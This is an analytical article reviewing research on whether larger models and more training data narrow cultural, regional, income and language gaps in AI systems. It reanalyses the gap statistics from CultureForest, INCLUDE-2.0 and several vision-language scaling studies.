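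Nearly all of the improvement came from the location tests, so a model that can tell where a photograph was taken may still not recognise the objects in it. Averaged over the three model sizes, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on the location tests and by 0.5 points on the naming tests. The L model's accuracy at naming Dollar Street objects fell from 51.9% to 51.0%.

Wang and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to estimate the error that would remain if training went on forever. For the H model, increasing the data from 1 to 100 billion pairs lowered this estimated error from 61.0% to 52.5% for locating Dollar Street pictures. The estimate for naming the objects in those pictures stayed at about 44%. When they attached their L-sized image encoders to a language model that answers questions about pictures, more data brought no consistent benefit.

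Model size affected location accuracy more than the amount of data did. With 100 billion pairs, B located 27.9% of Dollar Street pictures correctly and H 46.3%, a difference of 18 points. Increasing the data a hundredfold raised H's accuracy by 11 points. Wang and colleagues argue that model size is not a bottleneck, because more data would hardly have improved performance on rare cultural concepts if the models had been too small to learn them. That is hard to accept for average performance, given how much more accurate H was than B in their own results.

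### The gaps, by data and by size

The max-min gaps below, in points, are for the same nine models. Each is the difference between the best- and worst-served groups, out of four income groups for Dollar Street and six world regions for GeoDE.

| | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, B | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Dollar Street, L | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Dollar Street, H | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
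| GeoDE, B | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| GeoDE, L | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| GeoDE, H | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on 100 billion pairs reduces disparity, but the Dollar Street results give this little support. With more data, the gap between the richest and poorest households fell by 3.5 points for the B model, rose slightly for L and did not change for H. Part of the decrease for B came from a drop in accuracy for the richest households, from 62.0% to 61.0%, while accuracy for the poorest rose from 29.4% to 32.0%. On GeoDE, the gap fell by less than a point for all three model sizes.

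Each column shows the effect of model size. With 100 billion pairs, the income gap grew from 29.0 points for B to 30.4 for L and 32.1 for H. From B to H, the poorest households gained 2.1 points and the richest gained 5.1. The gap also grew in log-odds, from 1.20 to 1.33, so the widening is not an artefact of measuring in points.

These changes in the income gap could be noise. Pouget and colleagues set aside 4,307 Dollar Street pictures for testing. Four equal income groups would have about 1,077 pictures each, which is consistent with the percentages that Wang and colleagues published. If so, the standard error is about 2 points for each gap and up to 3 points for a change between two models. Neither B's narrowing with more data nor the widening with model size is clearly larger than that error. A strong tendency for scale to close the gap would still have been visible, but the gap was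 32.5 points for the smallest model with the least data and 32.1 points for the largest model with the most data.

With 100 billion training pairs, the regional gap on GeoDE fell from 4.4 points for the B model to 2.7 for the larger H model, but the other measures hardly changed.

| 100 billion pairs | Africa, errors | Europe, errors | Error ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 11.2% | 6.8% | 1.7 | 0.55 |
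| L | 6.6% | 3.8% | 1.7 | 0.59 |
| H | 6.4% | 3.8% | 1.7 | 0.56 |

The larger models gave both African and European users far fewer wrong answers, and the proportional drop was almost the same for both groups. The gap in points narrowed because of a ceiling effect.

### Languages with little text

The clearest evidence of catching up comes from low-resource languages. Crossmodal-3600 tests whether a model can find the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption, using 3,600 pictures captioned in 36 languages. Wang and colleagues count seven of these languages as low-resource: Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu. Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs raised average accuracy in these seven by 1.1 points for the B model, 2.1 for L and 2.8 for H. They report that the low-resource languages' advantage in gains over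 high-resource languages widens as models grow. The increase was not steady, with an advantage of 1.2 points for B, 0.8 for L and 1.5 for H, because the larger models' high-resource scores also improved.

The gap between the two groups' average accuracy, expressed in log-odds, shows the effects of data and size side by side:

| | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.78 | 1.46 | 1.37 |
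| L | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| H | 1.73 | 1.31 | 1.22 |

Training on a hundred times more data lowered the gap by 0.4 to 0.5. Making the model seven times larger helped the worse-served languages catch up a little with 100 billion pairs, lowering the gap by 0.15, but hardly at all with 1 billion, lowering it by 0.05. In percentage points, the larger model's gap at 100 billion pairs is slightly wider than the smaller model's (29.1 against 27.6), which is a floor effect.

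Telugu accounts for 0.036% of the web pages in the collection. With 1 billion pairs, the smaller model, B, found the right Telugu caption for 1.9% of pictures, and the larger model, H, for 3.6%. With 100 billion pairs, B found it for 19.5% and H for 34.7%, so the larger model could make much better use of Telugu text once there was enough of it. Maori accounts for only 0.001% of the pages, and none of the nine models found the right Maori caption for more than about 1% of pictures.

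A much smaller test gave a less favourable result for the larger model. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) compared two multilingual CLIP models, the larger of which had an image encoder seven times the size of the other's and a larger text encoder. The test checked whether a word such as "pedestrian" picked out the same part of a street scene in 12 other languages or scripts as in English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall of low-resource languages grew from 0.114 in the smaller model to 0.143 in the larger one. Arabic improved, while Basque and Luxembourgish got worse. The test used only 210 pictures and 11 words, and it measured agreement with English rather than accuracy.

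These results are weak evidence about culture, because a model can learn to read Swahili captions without learning anything about East African homes. Pouget and colleagues also looked through Crossmodal-3600 and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of its non-Western pictures. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 show cars.

### Giving seven languages a larger share

If scarce text is the problem, a developer can also increase the share of low-resource languages in the training data. The seven low-resource languages together made up 0.8% of the original data. Wang and colleagues raised each one to 1%, filled the remaining 93% with the original mix, and retrained the L model on all three datasets.

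| L model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource accuracy, original mix | 12.3% | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Low-resource accuracy, new mix | 21.2% | 28.0% | 29.9% |
| High-resource accuracy, original mix | 44.5% | 53.3% | 54.6% |
| High-resource accuracy, new mix | 43.8% | 52.5% | 54.3% |
| Difference in log-odds, original mix | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Difference in log-odds, new mix | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

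With 1 billion pairs, the new mix produced a smaller language gap than any of the nine original models had, including the largest one with 100 times the data. With 100 billion pairs, the new mix also had slightly higher low-resource accuracy than the H model with the original mix (29.1%). Accuracy in finding the right caption rose from 20.5% to 34.2% for Swahili and from 28.6% to 39.8% for Filipino, but it did not improve for Hindi, which had the largest share to begin with.

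With 100 billion pairs, performance fell by only 0.3 points on high-resource languages and by an average of 0.7 on the Western-centred benchmarks. More Swahili text makes a model better at Swahili but apparently does little to help it recognise ordinary objects photographed in Africa. The error rate for African pictures in GeoDE rose from 6.6% to 7.5%, and the regional gap widened from 2.8 points to 3.5.

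### What filters remove

Developers usually change the mix in the opposite direction, and many of the best-known image models were trained only on pictures with English captions. Pouget and colleagues measured the effect of this filtering using B-sized SigLIP models, each trained on 10 billion image-caption pairs. One version used only English pairs, another used pairs in all languages, and a third used the same multilingual pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained each version three times to check that the differences were not due to chance.

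Models trained on translated worldwide data recognised more landmarks than those trained on English-only data (49.5% against 43.8%) but did worse on ImageNet (68.2% against 70.4%). The English-only models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, for example the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. The income gap on Dollar Street was 32.5 points with English-only data and 27.4 with translated worldwide data, a larger reduction than Wang and colleagues got at any model size by using a hundred times more data. Accuracy rose for Africa and South America but fell for Europe and North America, so the regional gap narrowed partly because the best-served regions did worse.

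Developers usually report ImageNet and COCO scores, so English-only filtering looks like an improvement. Pouget and colleagues found that training on worldwide data first and finishing on English data partly avoids this tradeoff. When the last sixth of training used English data, ImageNet accuracy matched that of the English-only model, and landmark accuracy was 45.9%, which preserved a little over a third of the gain from worldwide data.

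Quality filters have a related effect. A common filter uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its picture, then discards the low-scoring pairs. Wang and colleagues trained L models on 5 billion English pairs selected this way and on 5 billion random English pairs, so the difference in results is due to the filter, not the language. After 30 billion examples, filtering lowered the average error on Western-centred benchmarks from 23.2% to 22.1% but raised the error on cultural tests from 49.5% to 55.0%. It also reduced accuracy in locating Dollar Street pictures from 27.5% to 17.2%.

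A likely reason is that a filter may classify a correct caption as a mismatch if the festival or dish it describes was rare in the filter's training data. A second filter, which Wang and colleagues trained on their own multilingual web data, had this problem too and did even worse on the cultural tests, with an average error of 61.8%.

But the income gap was smaller with CLIP-filtered data (30.1 points) than with random English data (32.7 points), because filtering lowered scores by 3.4 points for the richest households and 0.8 points for the poorest.

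### Room for more languages

Model size plays a more important role in a follow-up from Meta. For *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) dropped the English filter and built lists of concepts in more than 300 languages from Wikipedia and a multilingual dictionary. They matched captions against these lists and limited how many pictures of any common concept could enter the training data. They set a separate limit for each language so that rare concepts made up 6% of matches in every language. A single limit would have let common concepts crowd out rare ones in languages with few captions.

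Multilingual models often do worse in English than English-only ones, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Chuang and colleagues found that this problem depended on model size. Adding non-English data lowered an L-sized model's ImageNet accuracy from 79.5% to 78.8% but raised an H-sized model's from 80.4% to 81.3%. To improve, the H-sized model also needed 2.3 times as many training examples, so that it still saw as much English as before. Without the extra examples, its accuracy fell to 79.5%.

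A model with enough capacity can learn from worldwide data without performing worse for English speakers, which removes a major reason for filtering. This is a better argument for larger models than anything in the gap figures. The cultural benefit itself comes from the data. Switching the H-sized model from English to worldwide pairs, with the number of examples unchanged, raised its accuracy on landmarks from 52.8% to 65.8%, and training on 2.3 times as many pairs raised it to 69.0%. But as with 100 billion pairs, recognition of household objects barely improved. Accuracy on Dollar Street was 37.2%, 37.2% and 37.9% in the same three cases, and accuracy on GeoDE hardly changed either. These figures are averages over all regions, so they don't show whether any regional gap changed.

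The gap between languages remained. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports that MetaCLIP 2 found the right caption for 79.8% of pictures in high-resource languages and 44.1% in five low-resource ones. When the researchers replaced the model's internal summary of each caption partway through the text encoder, the low-resource figure rose to 73.4%. As a check, they inserted the summary of a random English caption instead, and accuracy fell sharply. The image encoder did not change, so most of the loss must have arisen before that point in the text encoder.

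## Social norms in 53 countries and regions

*CultureForest*, a benchmark from June 2026, asks language models about manners and customs in written English. Its scores therefore don't depend on recognising local objects or reading the local language, either of which can cause an image model to do badly in a region. *CultureForest* compares models of different sizes on 53 countries and regions and states outright that scaling does not relieve the imbalance between them, but its results support a weaker claim.

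### A greeting in Kabul

The benchmark has 5,378 questions on eight topics, including etiquette, naming and business culture. Each question is based on three norms from the Cultural Atlas. To write the questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first described a scene and then wrote four possible responses. Three break one norm each, and the fourth respects all three. GPT-4.1 then made the questions harder by adding irrelevant detail and giving each mistake a friendly excuse.

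One question takes place at an engagement party in a private home in Kabul. A young Afghan man who has just returned from studying abroad wants to greet his female cousin, and some of the guests barely know him. Three norms apply:

- People should use the right hand to gesture, touch others or offer things.
- Men and women should not touch, beyond a possible first handshake, in front of people they don't know well.
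- Winking at someone of the opposite sex is highly offensive.

In the first response, he offers his left hand because he is holding a box in his right. In the second, he shakes hands correctly but also touches her shoulder, and in the third, he winks. In the correct response, he stops a short distance away, puts his right hand on his chest and greets her in words. The second response is debatable because the Cultural Atlas also allows friendly touching among relatives at home, so it counts as wrong only because of the other guests.

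Models answer each question in three modes. In the easy mode, they choose one of the four responses. In the middle mode, they see one response at a time and judge whether it is appropriate. A question apparently counts as correct only if all four judgments are right. If each judgment counted separately, a model that approved every response would score 25%, but Phi-3.5-mini averaged just 0.47%. Random guessing would score about 6% when all four judgments must be right.

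In the hard mode, the model has to explain in its own words how the man should greet his cousin. C-Verifier, a second model that the developers trained for this purpose, checks whether the answer satisfies each norm, violates it or is neutral. Scores in this mode run from −100 to 100, so a regional gap can exceed 100 points. Halving a hard-mode gap makes it roughly comparable with a gap in percentage points.

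### Testing the claim about scale

The developers' scaling analysis covers Qwen3.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Average performance rises consistently with model size, but the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring countries does not shrink, and it widens in the middle mode.

The main results table also includes two sizes of an older family, Qwen2.5. These are the max-min gaps, in points, for the smallest and largest model listed from each family:

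| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.3 | 44.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 15.0 | 34.6 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 19.3 | 17.3 | 100.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 20.5 | 50.6 | 78.2 |

The larger model has a smaller gap in four of the six comparisons, including all three for Qwen2.5. The gap grows in the other two, by only 1.2 points in one and from 17.3 to 50.6 points in the other, which uses the middle mode. This second increase is by far the largest change in the table and looks like strong evidence that increasing model size widens the gap.

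But the 0.8-billion model averaged only 7% in the middle mode, about what coin tosses would give. Formatting mistakes made up 0.05% of its errors, so they do not explain the low score. Its 17.3-point gap is small because its accuracy is so close to zero (a floor effect), and most of that gap is noise. If the model's true accuracy were 7% in every country, chance alone would produce a gap of 13 or 14 points.

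The increase may also disappear if the gap is measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. A gap of 50.6 points is a difference of at least 2.2 in log-odds, with the minimum occurring when the best and worst scores are equally far above and below 50%. If the small model's worst country had scored 2% and its best 19.3%, its difference in log-odds would have been 2.5. The small model's results are therefore a poor baseline for judging whether the gap grew.

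*CultureForest* has uneven numbers of questions per country, which adds to the noise. New Zealand has 312, Timor-Leste 262 and the United States 67, while Mexico, Palestine and Zimbabwe have 50 each. Half of the countries have 74 or fewer. With these counts, a model whose true accuracy was the same in every country would still be expected to show the following gaps:

| True accuracy in every country | Max-min gap expected from chance |
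|---|---|
| 50% | about 26 points |
| 80% | about 21 points |
| 90% | about 16 points |

This makes the easy mode almost useless for studying regional gaps. Qwen2.5's gap fell from 20.3 to 15.0 points, which is about the drop expected from chance if accuracy were the same in every country and rose from 80% to 90%. Chance alone could also explain GPT-5.2's 14.8-point gap.

The middle mode is more informative because its gaps of 34.6 and 50.6 points are too large to be explained by chance, so the larger models do perform unequally. It is less clear whether Qwen2.5's gap narrowed. The observed drop was 10 points, but the change would have a standard error of up to about 12 points if the best and worst countries had 74 questions each and scores were near 50%.

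In the hard mode, even if every answer scored either −100 or 100, chance would produce a gap of only about 53 points, much smaller than the observed gaps. Qwen3.5's gap fell by 22.7 points between the smallest and largest model, equivalent to about 11 points on an ordinary percentage scale, while Qwen2.5's barely changed.

The table therefore supports the claim that larger models still have wide regional gaps, but it does not establish that increasing model size fails to narrow them. In the one case where the gap widened sharply, the smaller model scored at about chance level.

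An older benchmark, *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), has a similar problem. It also draws its norms from the Cultural Atlas, and it tests models on 2,633 short scenes. Llama-2-70B and other strong models did better on English-speaking countries than on a group of African and Islamic ones, while weaker models such as Llama-2-13B did badly on all of them. Rao and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of Western cultural cues. That may be right, but a floor effect would also produce small regional gaps in weak models.

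### The same countries at the bottom

*CultureForest* ranked the countries by each model's score and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle mode, correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, excluding Llama 4 Scout, whose ranking was very different. In the hard mode, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.98, and Llama 4 Scout's ranking was similar to the others.

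Such agreement could reflect either real performance gaps or harder questions for some countries, as with the languages that Uppadhyay and colleagues compared. The developers attribute it to preferences that the models share, which is plausible because models from different companies learn from much of the same web text.

The results on family life suggest that the particular questions matter a great deal. This topic has only 66 questions for 53 countries, or just over one per country on average. In the middle mode, models hardly agreed on which countries were difficult, with an average correlation of 0.33. In the hard mode, the correlation was 0.96, the highest of any topic. One or two questions cannot reliably measure what a model knows about family life in a country, so the nearly identical rankings in the hard mode must come largely from the particular questions or from how C-Verifier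 scores the answers.

For example, a sensible answer about the greeting in Kabul would tell the man to put his hand on his heart and not to touch his cousin. It probably wouldn't mention winking, because few people would think of doing it. Under the scoring instructions, an answer with no clear evidence about a norm counts as neutral, so good advice can miss credit for one of the three norms.

C-Verifier often rates answers as neutral but very rarely as violating a norm. For GPT-5.2, it rated 66% to 70% of answers as satisfying the norm, 29% to 33% as neutral and less than 1% as violating it, depending on how strict the norm was. For the smallest Qwen3.5 model, it rated half or more as neutral. Low scores in the hard mode must therefore come mainly from norms that answers leave out. A model may leave out a norm because it doesn't know it, but some norms are also less likely to come up in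 a short answer. If a country happens to have many such norms, part of its disadvantage would remain however large the models became.

### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, which uses more compute during answering rather than training. This has greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. On *CultureForest*, it raised average scores only slightly and widened the max-min gap in the easy and middle modes. The middle-mode result is more credible, because the easy-mode gaps are so close to what chance would produce that a small widening means little.

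A likely reason for the small gains is that reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. *CultureScope* (2025), another test of cultural understanding, found that larger models generally did better, but that deeper reasoning did not necessarily help when a model lacked knowledge of the culture. Reasoning could therefore widen regional gaps by helping more with well-documented countries, about which models have learned more facts.

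Other results are mixed. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model did better, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model did worse. The Qwen model improved significantly once the researchers gave it relevant cultural norms, which also suggests that it had lacked facts to reason from.

The language a model reasons in may also matter. In *x1* (2026), researchers trained models to reason in a language associated with the culture they were asked about. At every model size in the study, the trained models recalled fewer cultural facts per answer than the original versions, but those facts were about 6% to 8% more likely to be correct.

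*Macaron* (2026) reports better results for reasoning. It compares accuracy on the same culturally grounded questions in English and in local languages. Closed models that reason before answering averaged 80.8%, and their multiple-choice accuracy was only 1.3 points lower in local languages than in English. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 58.0%, and their accuracy dropped much more. But the two groups also differ in developer, size and training data, so reasoning may not explain the difference, and a gap between languages is not the same as a gap between countries.

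### Knowing a norm and applying it

To find out why models fail, *CultureForest* tested separately whether each model knew the norms behind the questions. It paired every norm with a false version, for instance that winking at a woman is welcome. A model counted as knowing the norm only if it called the original true and the false version false. The paper then compared middle-mode accuracy on questions where the model knew at least two of the three norms with accuracy on the rest.

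Knowing the norms made practically no difference to how well the Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters answered questions. Models with 4 billion or more parameters knew considerably more norms and did much better on questions whose norms they knew. The developers interpret this to mean that the smallest models know some norms but can't use them, and that the ability to apply cultural knowledge emerges with scale.

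A simpler explanation, also consistent with the data, is that some of the smallest models' apparent knowledge comes from lucky guesses, which would not help them answer the questions. A model that answers true or false at random passes the test for any one norm a quarter of the time, and would appear to know at least two out of three norms for about 16% of questions. The smallest models also get so few questions right that there is little room for a difference between the two sets.

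Larger models seem to have trouble using what they have learned. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy of the leading models even though it had learned the smallest share of norms. Adding the three relevant norms to the prompt improved every leading model's accuracy, but none overtook the others. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the benefit of adding the norms grew with model size, then levelled off.

Models can answer some questions correctly without local knowledge. In one question, a foreign businessperson in Nepal tries to renegotiate a contract's price after a senior manager has confirmed it. Claude Sonnet 4 called this inappropriate, mostly because it would be bad faith in almost any business culture. Larger models were also more accurate on questions whose norms they did not know, probably in part because of this kind of general inference. Such inference would help less in countries with unusual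 customs, so the gain in average accuracy may not be equal across countries.

Other studies have found a similar gap between recognising a norm and acting on it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B often identified a taboo correctly but failed to act on that knowledge. The models also knew fewer taboos from Orthodox Europe and from West and South Asia than from English-speaking countries. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model picked the right meaning of a culture-specific term in a multiple-choice question and then mistranslated the same term. Translations improved when the models first had to list and explain such terms, so the models had at least some of the knowledge they needed.

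Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, provide the most detailed evidence on how this affects countries differently. They built 9,261 scenarios from Cultural Atlas norms for 75 countries and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. The models had to say what someone in each scenario should do, such as a host who receives a wrapped present, either by choosing between two options or by giving advice freely. When the prompt named the country, they chose the right option in 76% to 87% of scenarios but gave advice that matched the norm in only 58% to 75%.

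The researchers compared the free advice for five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) with the advice for the other 70. The ranges below cover the three models. The log-odds are calculated from the published averages and gaps.

| Information in the prompt | Gap in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the country nor the norm | 21.8 to 26.3 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
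| The country and the correct norm | 0.8 to 3.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Naming the country without the norm reduced the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. Much of the initial gap therefore came from models giving advice suited to English-speaking countries by default. Stating the norm as well removed most of the remaining gap. The difference in log-odds also fell, so a ceiling effect does not explain all of the narrowing. Once models had the relevant information, they could apply it almost as well for other countries as for English-speaking ones.

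This suggests that regional gaps depend more on which norms a model recalls than on how well it can follow them. A larger model would narrow the gap if its extra capacity went into remembering customs that are rare in the training data, but if it mainly became better at applying norms, every country would benefit. Arif and colleagues tested only one size from each model family, so their results cannot show which happens.

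Supplying norms also carries a risk if they are wrong. When the prompt named the country but stated the opposite of its real norm, only 16% to 43% of the advice still matched the real one. Missing knowledge does not fully explain this. When the researchers blocked the false statement from influencing later processing in Llama and Gemma, the right answer returned in more than 85% of the cases where the model had answered correctly from the country name alone. Despite the false norm, advice was correct 8 to 17 percentage points more often for English-speaking countries than for the others. Models also tended to stay correct for the same countries, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.71.

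### Norms from an Australian website

*CultureForest*, *NormAd* and Arif and colleagues' benchmark all depend on the Cultural Atlas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent sources. According to Cultural Atlas' *Our Process*, the site's researchers interview members of each community, who then check the text before outside experts review it. But Cultural Atlas' *FAQ* says that most of these community members and researchers live in Australia and that some content may reflect an Australian context. The site chose countries mainly by the size of their migrant populations in Australia, which may explain why *CultureForest* has almost as many questions about Oceania (589) as about all of Africa (591).

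Rao and colleagues point out that the Cultural Atlas describes only the dominant culture of each country. A model could therefore lose points for an answer that people in a particular region, generation or social class would consider correct. This would affect comparisons between larger and smaller models if the larger ones have learned more about such variation. Larger models may also have memorised more of the Cultural Atlas, which is freely available online. In that case, their higher scores would partly reflect familiarity with one website's wording.

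GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and is also one of the models tested in *CultureForest*, which could affect the results because a model may find its own scenarios easier. Rao and colleagues warn of the same possible advantage for GPT-4, which generated their scenes. Three human reviewers found that in 99.6% of *CultureForest*'s questions, only the designated response respected all three norms. The reviewers had instructions to judge only by the norms provided, not by their own knowledge. Their agreement shows that the questions follow the Cultural Atlas, but not that people in the places described would give the same answers.

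C-Verifier is another source of error in the hard mode. When the developers tested it on answers from models left out of its training, it rated 81% to 86% of them correctly, compared with 61% to 81% for GPT-5.2, so at least 14% of its ratings were wrong. Random mistakes would make differences between countries harder to detect. If C-Verifier made more mistakes about some countries' norms than others, it would create false regional gaps in every model's results.

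## Exam questions in 91 languages

*CultureForest* uses only English questions, but many people use AI models in other languages. If a model wrongly answers a question in Twi about a festival in Ghana, it may lack information about the festival or have trouble with Twi. The benchmark *INCLUDE-2.0* separates these two explanations better than earlier tests. It has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries, each with an English translation.

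### Four types of knowledge

The first version of the benchmark was much coarser. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, collected about 197,000 questions in 44 languages but labelled whole exams as regional or not, because labelling each question would have cost too much. For the new version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted the individual questions into four types:

| Type | Answer | Example topic |
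|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | The same everywhere | A law of physics |
| Region-conditional | Depends on a country's rules or institutions | Which medicines need a prescription |
| Region-anchored | A fixed fact about a place, widely documented | A major war or treaty |
| Region-embedded | A fixed fact about a place, found mostly in local sources | A traditional musical instrument |

*Beyond translation* (2025), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university that led the project, describes a typical failure on region-conditional knowledge. A user asks in Greek about local traffic rules and gets a fluent Greek answer based on UK law. This kind of knowledge also includes disputed history, and the article gives the example of why Alexander the Great burned Persepolis. A Persian account might attribute the burning to contempt for Persian culture, and a Greek one to revenge for Xerxes' invasion.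 Romanou and colleagues warn that accepting only one answer to such questions rewards a single authority's view.

Telling region-anchored facts from region-embedded ones requires judging whether major English-language reference works reliably cover a fact. Two people who labelled a sample of 100 questions agreed on 76% of them, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them about 80% of the time. Random labelling mistakes would make the two types look more alike than they are. But GPT-5.5 might be more likely to label a fact as local when it doesn't know it, which would exaggerate the difference for similar models.

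### Asking everything twice

Each model answers every question once in the original language and once in English. If it is right only in English, it probably has the knowledge but reads the original language badly. If it is wrong both times, it probably lacks the knowledge. Region-agnostic questions serve as a control. If a model does worse on physics in Telugu than in English, a lack of regional knowledge can't explain the difference.

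On the three regional question types combined, four leading commercial models were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate in the original language than in English. Of 20 open-weight models, 18 were more accurate in English, by up to 11.0 points. This English advantage fell with model size, from 11.0 points for Llama 3.1-8B to 2.6 points for Llama 3.1-70B. Gemma 3-4B was 3.9 points more accurate in English, while Gemma 3-27B was slightly more accurate in the original languages.

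Romanou and colleagues tested whether regional knowledge is especially hard for models to recall in the original language by looking at questions that a model had answered correctly in English. In the original language, Llama 3.1-8B got 57.5% of the regional questions and 54.2% of the region-agnostic ones wrong. The difference was at most 5.8 percentage points for any model, so most of the loss seems to come from general difficulty with the language.

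Even this small extra loss on regional questions may not be real. Models find these questions harder, so more of their correct answers in English are lucky guesses, which a model guessing again among four options would get wrong three times out of four. Plain accuracy suggests the opposite, since translation into English helped less, or hurt more, on regional questions than on region-agnostic ones in all 23 models in the main results. For Llama 3.1-8B, it raised accuracy by 16.3 points on region-agnostic questions and 11.0 on regional ones.

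Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, reached a similar result with 79 models and 13 languages other than English. They estimated each model's ability in log-odds, allowing for the difficulty of each question. On questions without cultural content, models did better in English than in each of the other languages, by an average of 0.79 log-odds. After subtracting this gap, they found that models had better access to cultural knowledge in the local language in 98% of model-language pairs. Poor results in a local language can therefore hide a model's cultural knowledge.

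Zhang and colleagues also plotted results by model size for four model families. Larger models tended to do better on cultural questions in the local language relative to English, though the trend was almost flat for Qwen 3. The advantage that remained after subtracting the general handicap rose at first, then levelled off or declined in some families. This partly confirms the pattern in *INCLUDE-2.0*, but the two studies aren't fully independent, because the cultural questions for eight of the 13 languages came from the first version of *INCLUDE*.

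Both comparisons depend on good translations. Native speakers checked the translations Zhang and colleagues used and rated 0% to 7% of them as poor, depending on the language. GPT-5.5 translated *INCLUDE-2.0*, and people did not check all of the translations. On region-agnostic questions, which need no regional knowledge, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% in the original languages and 75.5% in English. Translation may have spoiled some questions. The benchmark's largest subject is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, and a question about spelling or grammar may make little sense once translated into English.

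### Model size and the language gap

Romanou and colleagues tested whether larger models have a smaller gap between English and the original language. They used only region-agnostic questions, so that missing regional knowledge would not affect the result, and only open-weight models, because the commercial models' developers do not publish parameter counts. The test therefore concerns language ability and cannot show whether larger models know relatively more about neglected regions.

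In simplified form, their regression is

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ · log N + β₂ · c + β₃ · c · log N

where N is the number of parameters, measured relative to the average model, and c is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The full version also gives each model family, language and question its own baseline, and lets accuracy rise with size at a different rate in each family.

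| Coefficient | Estimate | Credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| β₁, benefit of size in English | 0.430 | 0.138 to 0.727 |
| β₂, handicap of the original language | −0.371 | −0.616 to −0.141 |
| β₃, change in that handicap with size | 0.079 | −0.214 to 0.447 |

Larger models were more accurate, and models of average size did worse in the original language. The interaction term β₃ is positive, which would mean that the gap narrows with size, but its credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) includes zero. Romanou and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable evidence of narrowing. A second version of the regression, without separate baselines for the questions, gave almost the same result (0.058, from −0.272 to 0.383).

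But the gap shrinks as models get larger in four of the five model families that have more than one size in the main results. The figures below are calculated from the published accuracies on region-agnostic questions.

| Family, smallest and largest model | Gap in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion parameters | 16.3, then 10.1 | 0.66, then 0.43 |
| Gemma 3, 4 and 27 billion | 9.2, then 4.0 | 0.37, then 0.18 |
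| Qwen 3, 8 and 32 billion | 9.6, then 7.3 | 0.42, then 0.34 |
| Aya Expanse, 8 and 32 billion | 16.5, then 13.0 | 0.67, then 0.53 |
| Apertus, 8 and 70 billion | 9.2, then 9.2 | 0.37, then 0.37 |

These figures are consistent with the regression. If the size term uses natural logarithms, as is usual, β₃ is the narrowing for each 2.7-fold increase in size. Calculated the same way, the narrowing is about 0.11 for Llama, 0.10 for both Gemma and Aya, 0.06 for Qwen and zero for Apertus. The average across the five families is 0.07, close to the regression's 0.079.

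The regression's interval is wide: a tenfold increase in size could do anything from widening the gap by 0.5 in log-odds to narrowing it by 1.0, which would be more than enough to eliminate it. The table shows a consistent direction in four model families but gives no measure of uncertainty, and a fifth family, Apertus, does not follow the pattern.

The regression also included very small models that the main results leave out, such as Gemma and Qwen versions with under a billion parameters. Models that small probably guess often in either language, so their language gap is small (a floor effect). If the gap first widens as models learn to answer in English and then narrows as they learn other languages, a straight line fitted to all sizes would be nearly flat. Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by leaving out any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions.

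The width of the interval is harder to explain. Mathematics, physics and chemistry alone account for more than 31,000 questions, and the regression estimates one interaction for all families rather than one for each. Both should make the estimate more precise, so the approximate method used to fit the regression may be partly responsible. The language gap is more likely to narrow modestly with model size than not to narrow at all, but the regression does not establish this.

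### Widely documented and local facts

A larger model may read Twi better and still know little about Ghana. Comparing results on region-anchored and region-embedded questions gives some idea of whether extra size helps models learn facts that appear mostly in local sources. The comparison is between kinds of fact rather than regions, but it is relevant to regional gaps because English-language sources cover some countries far more thoroughly than others.

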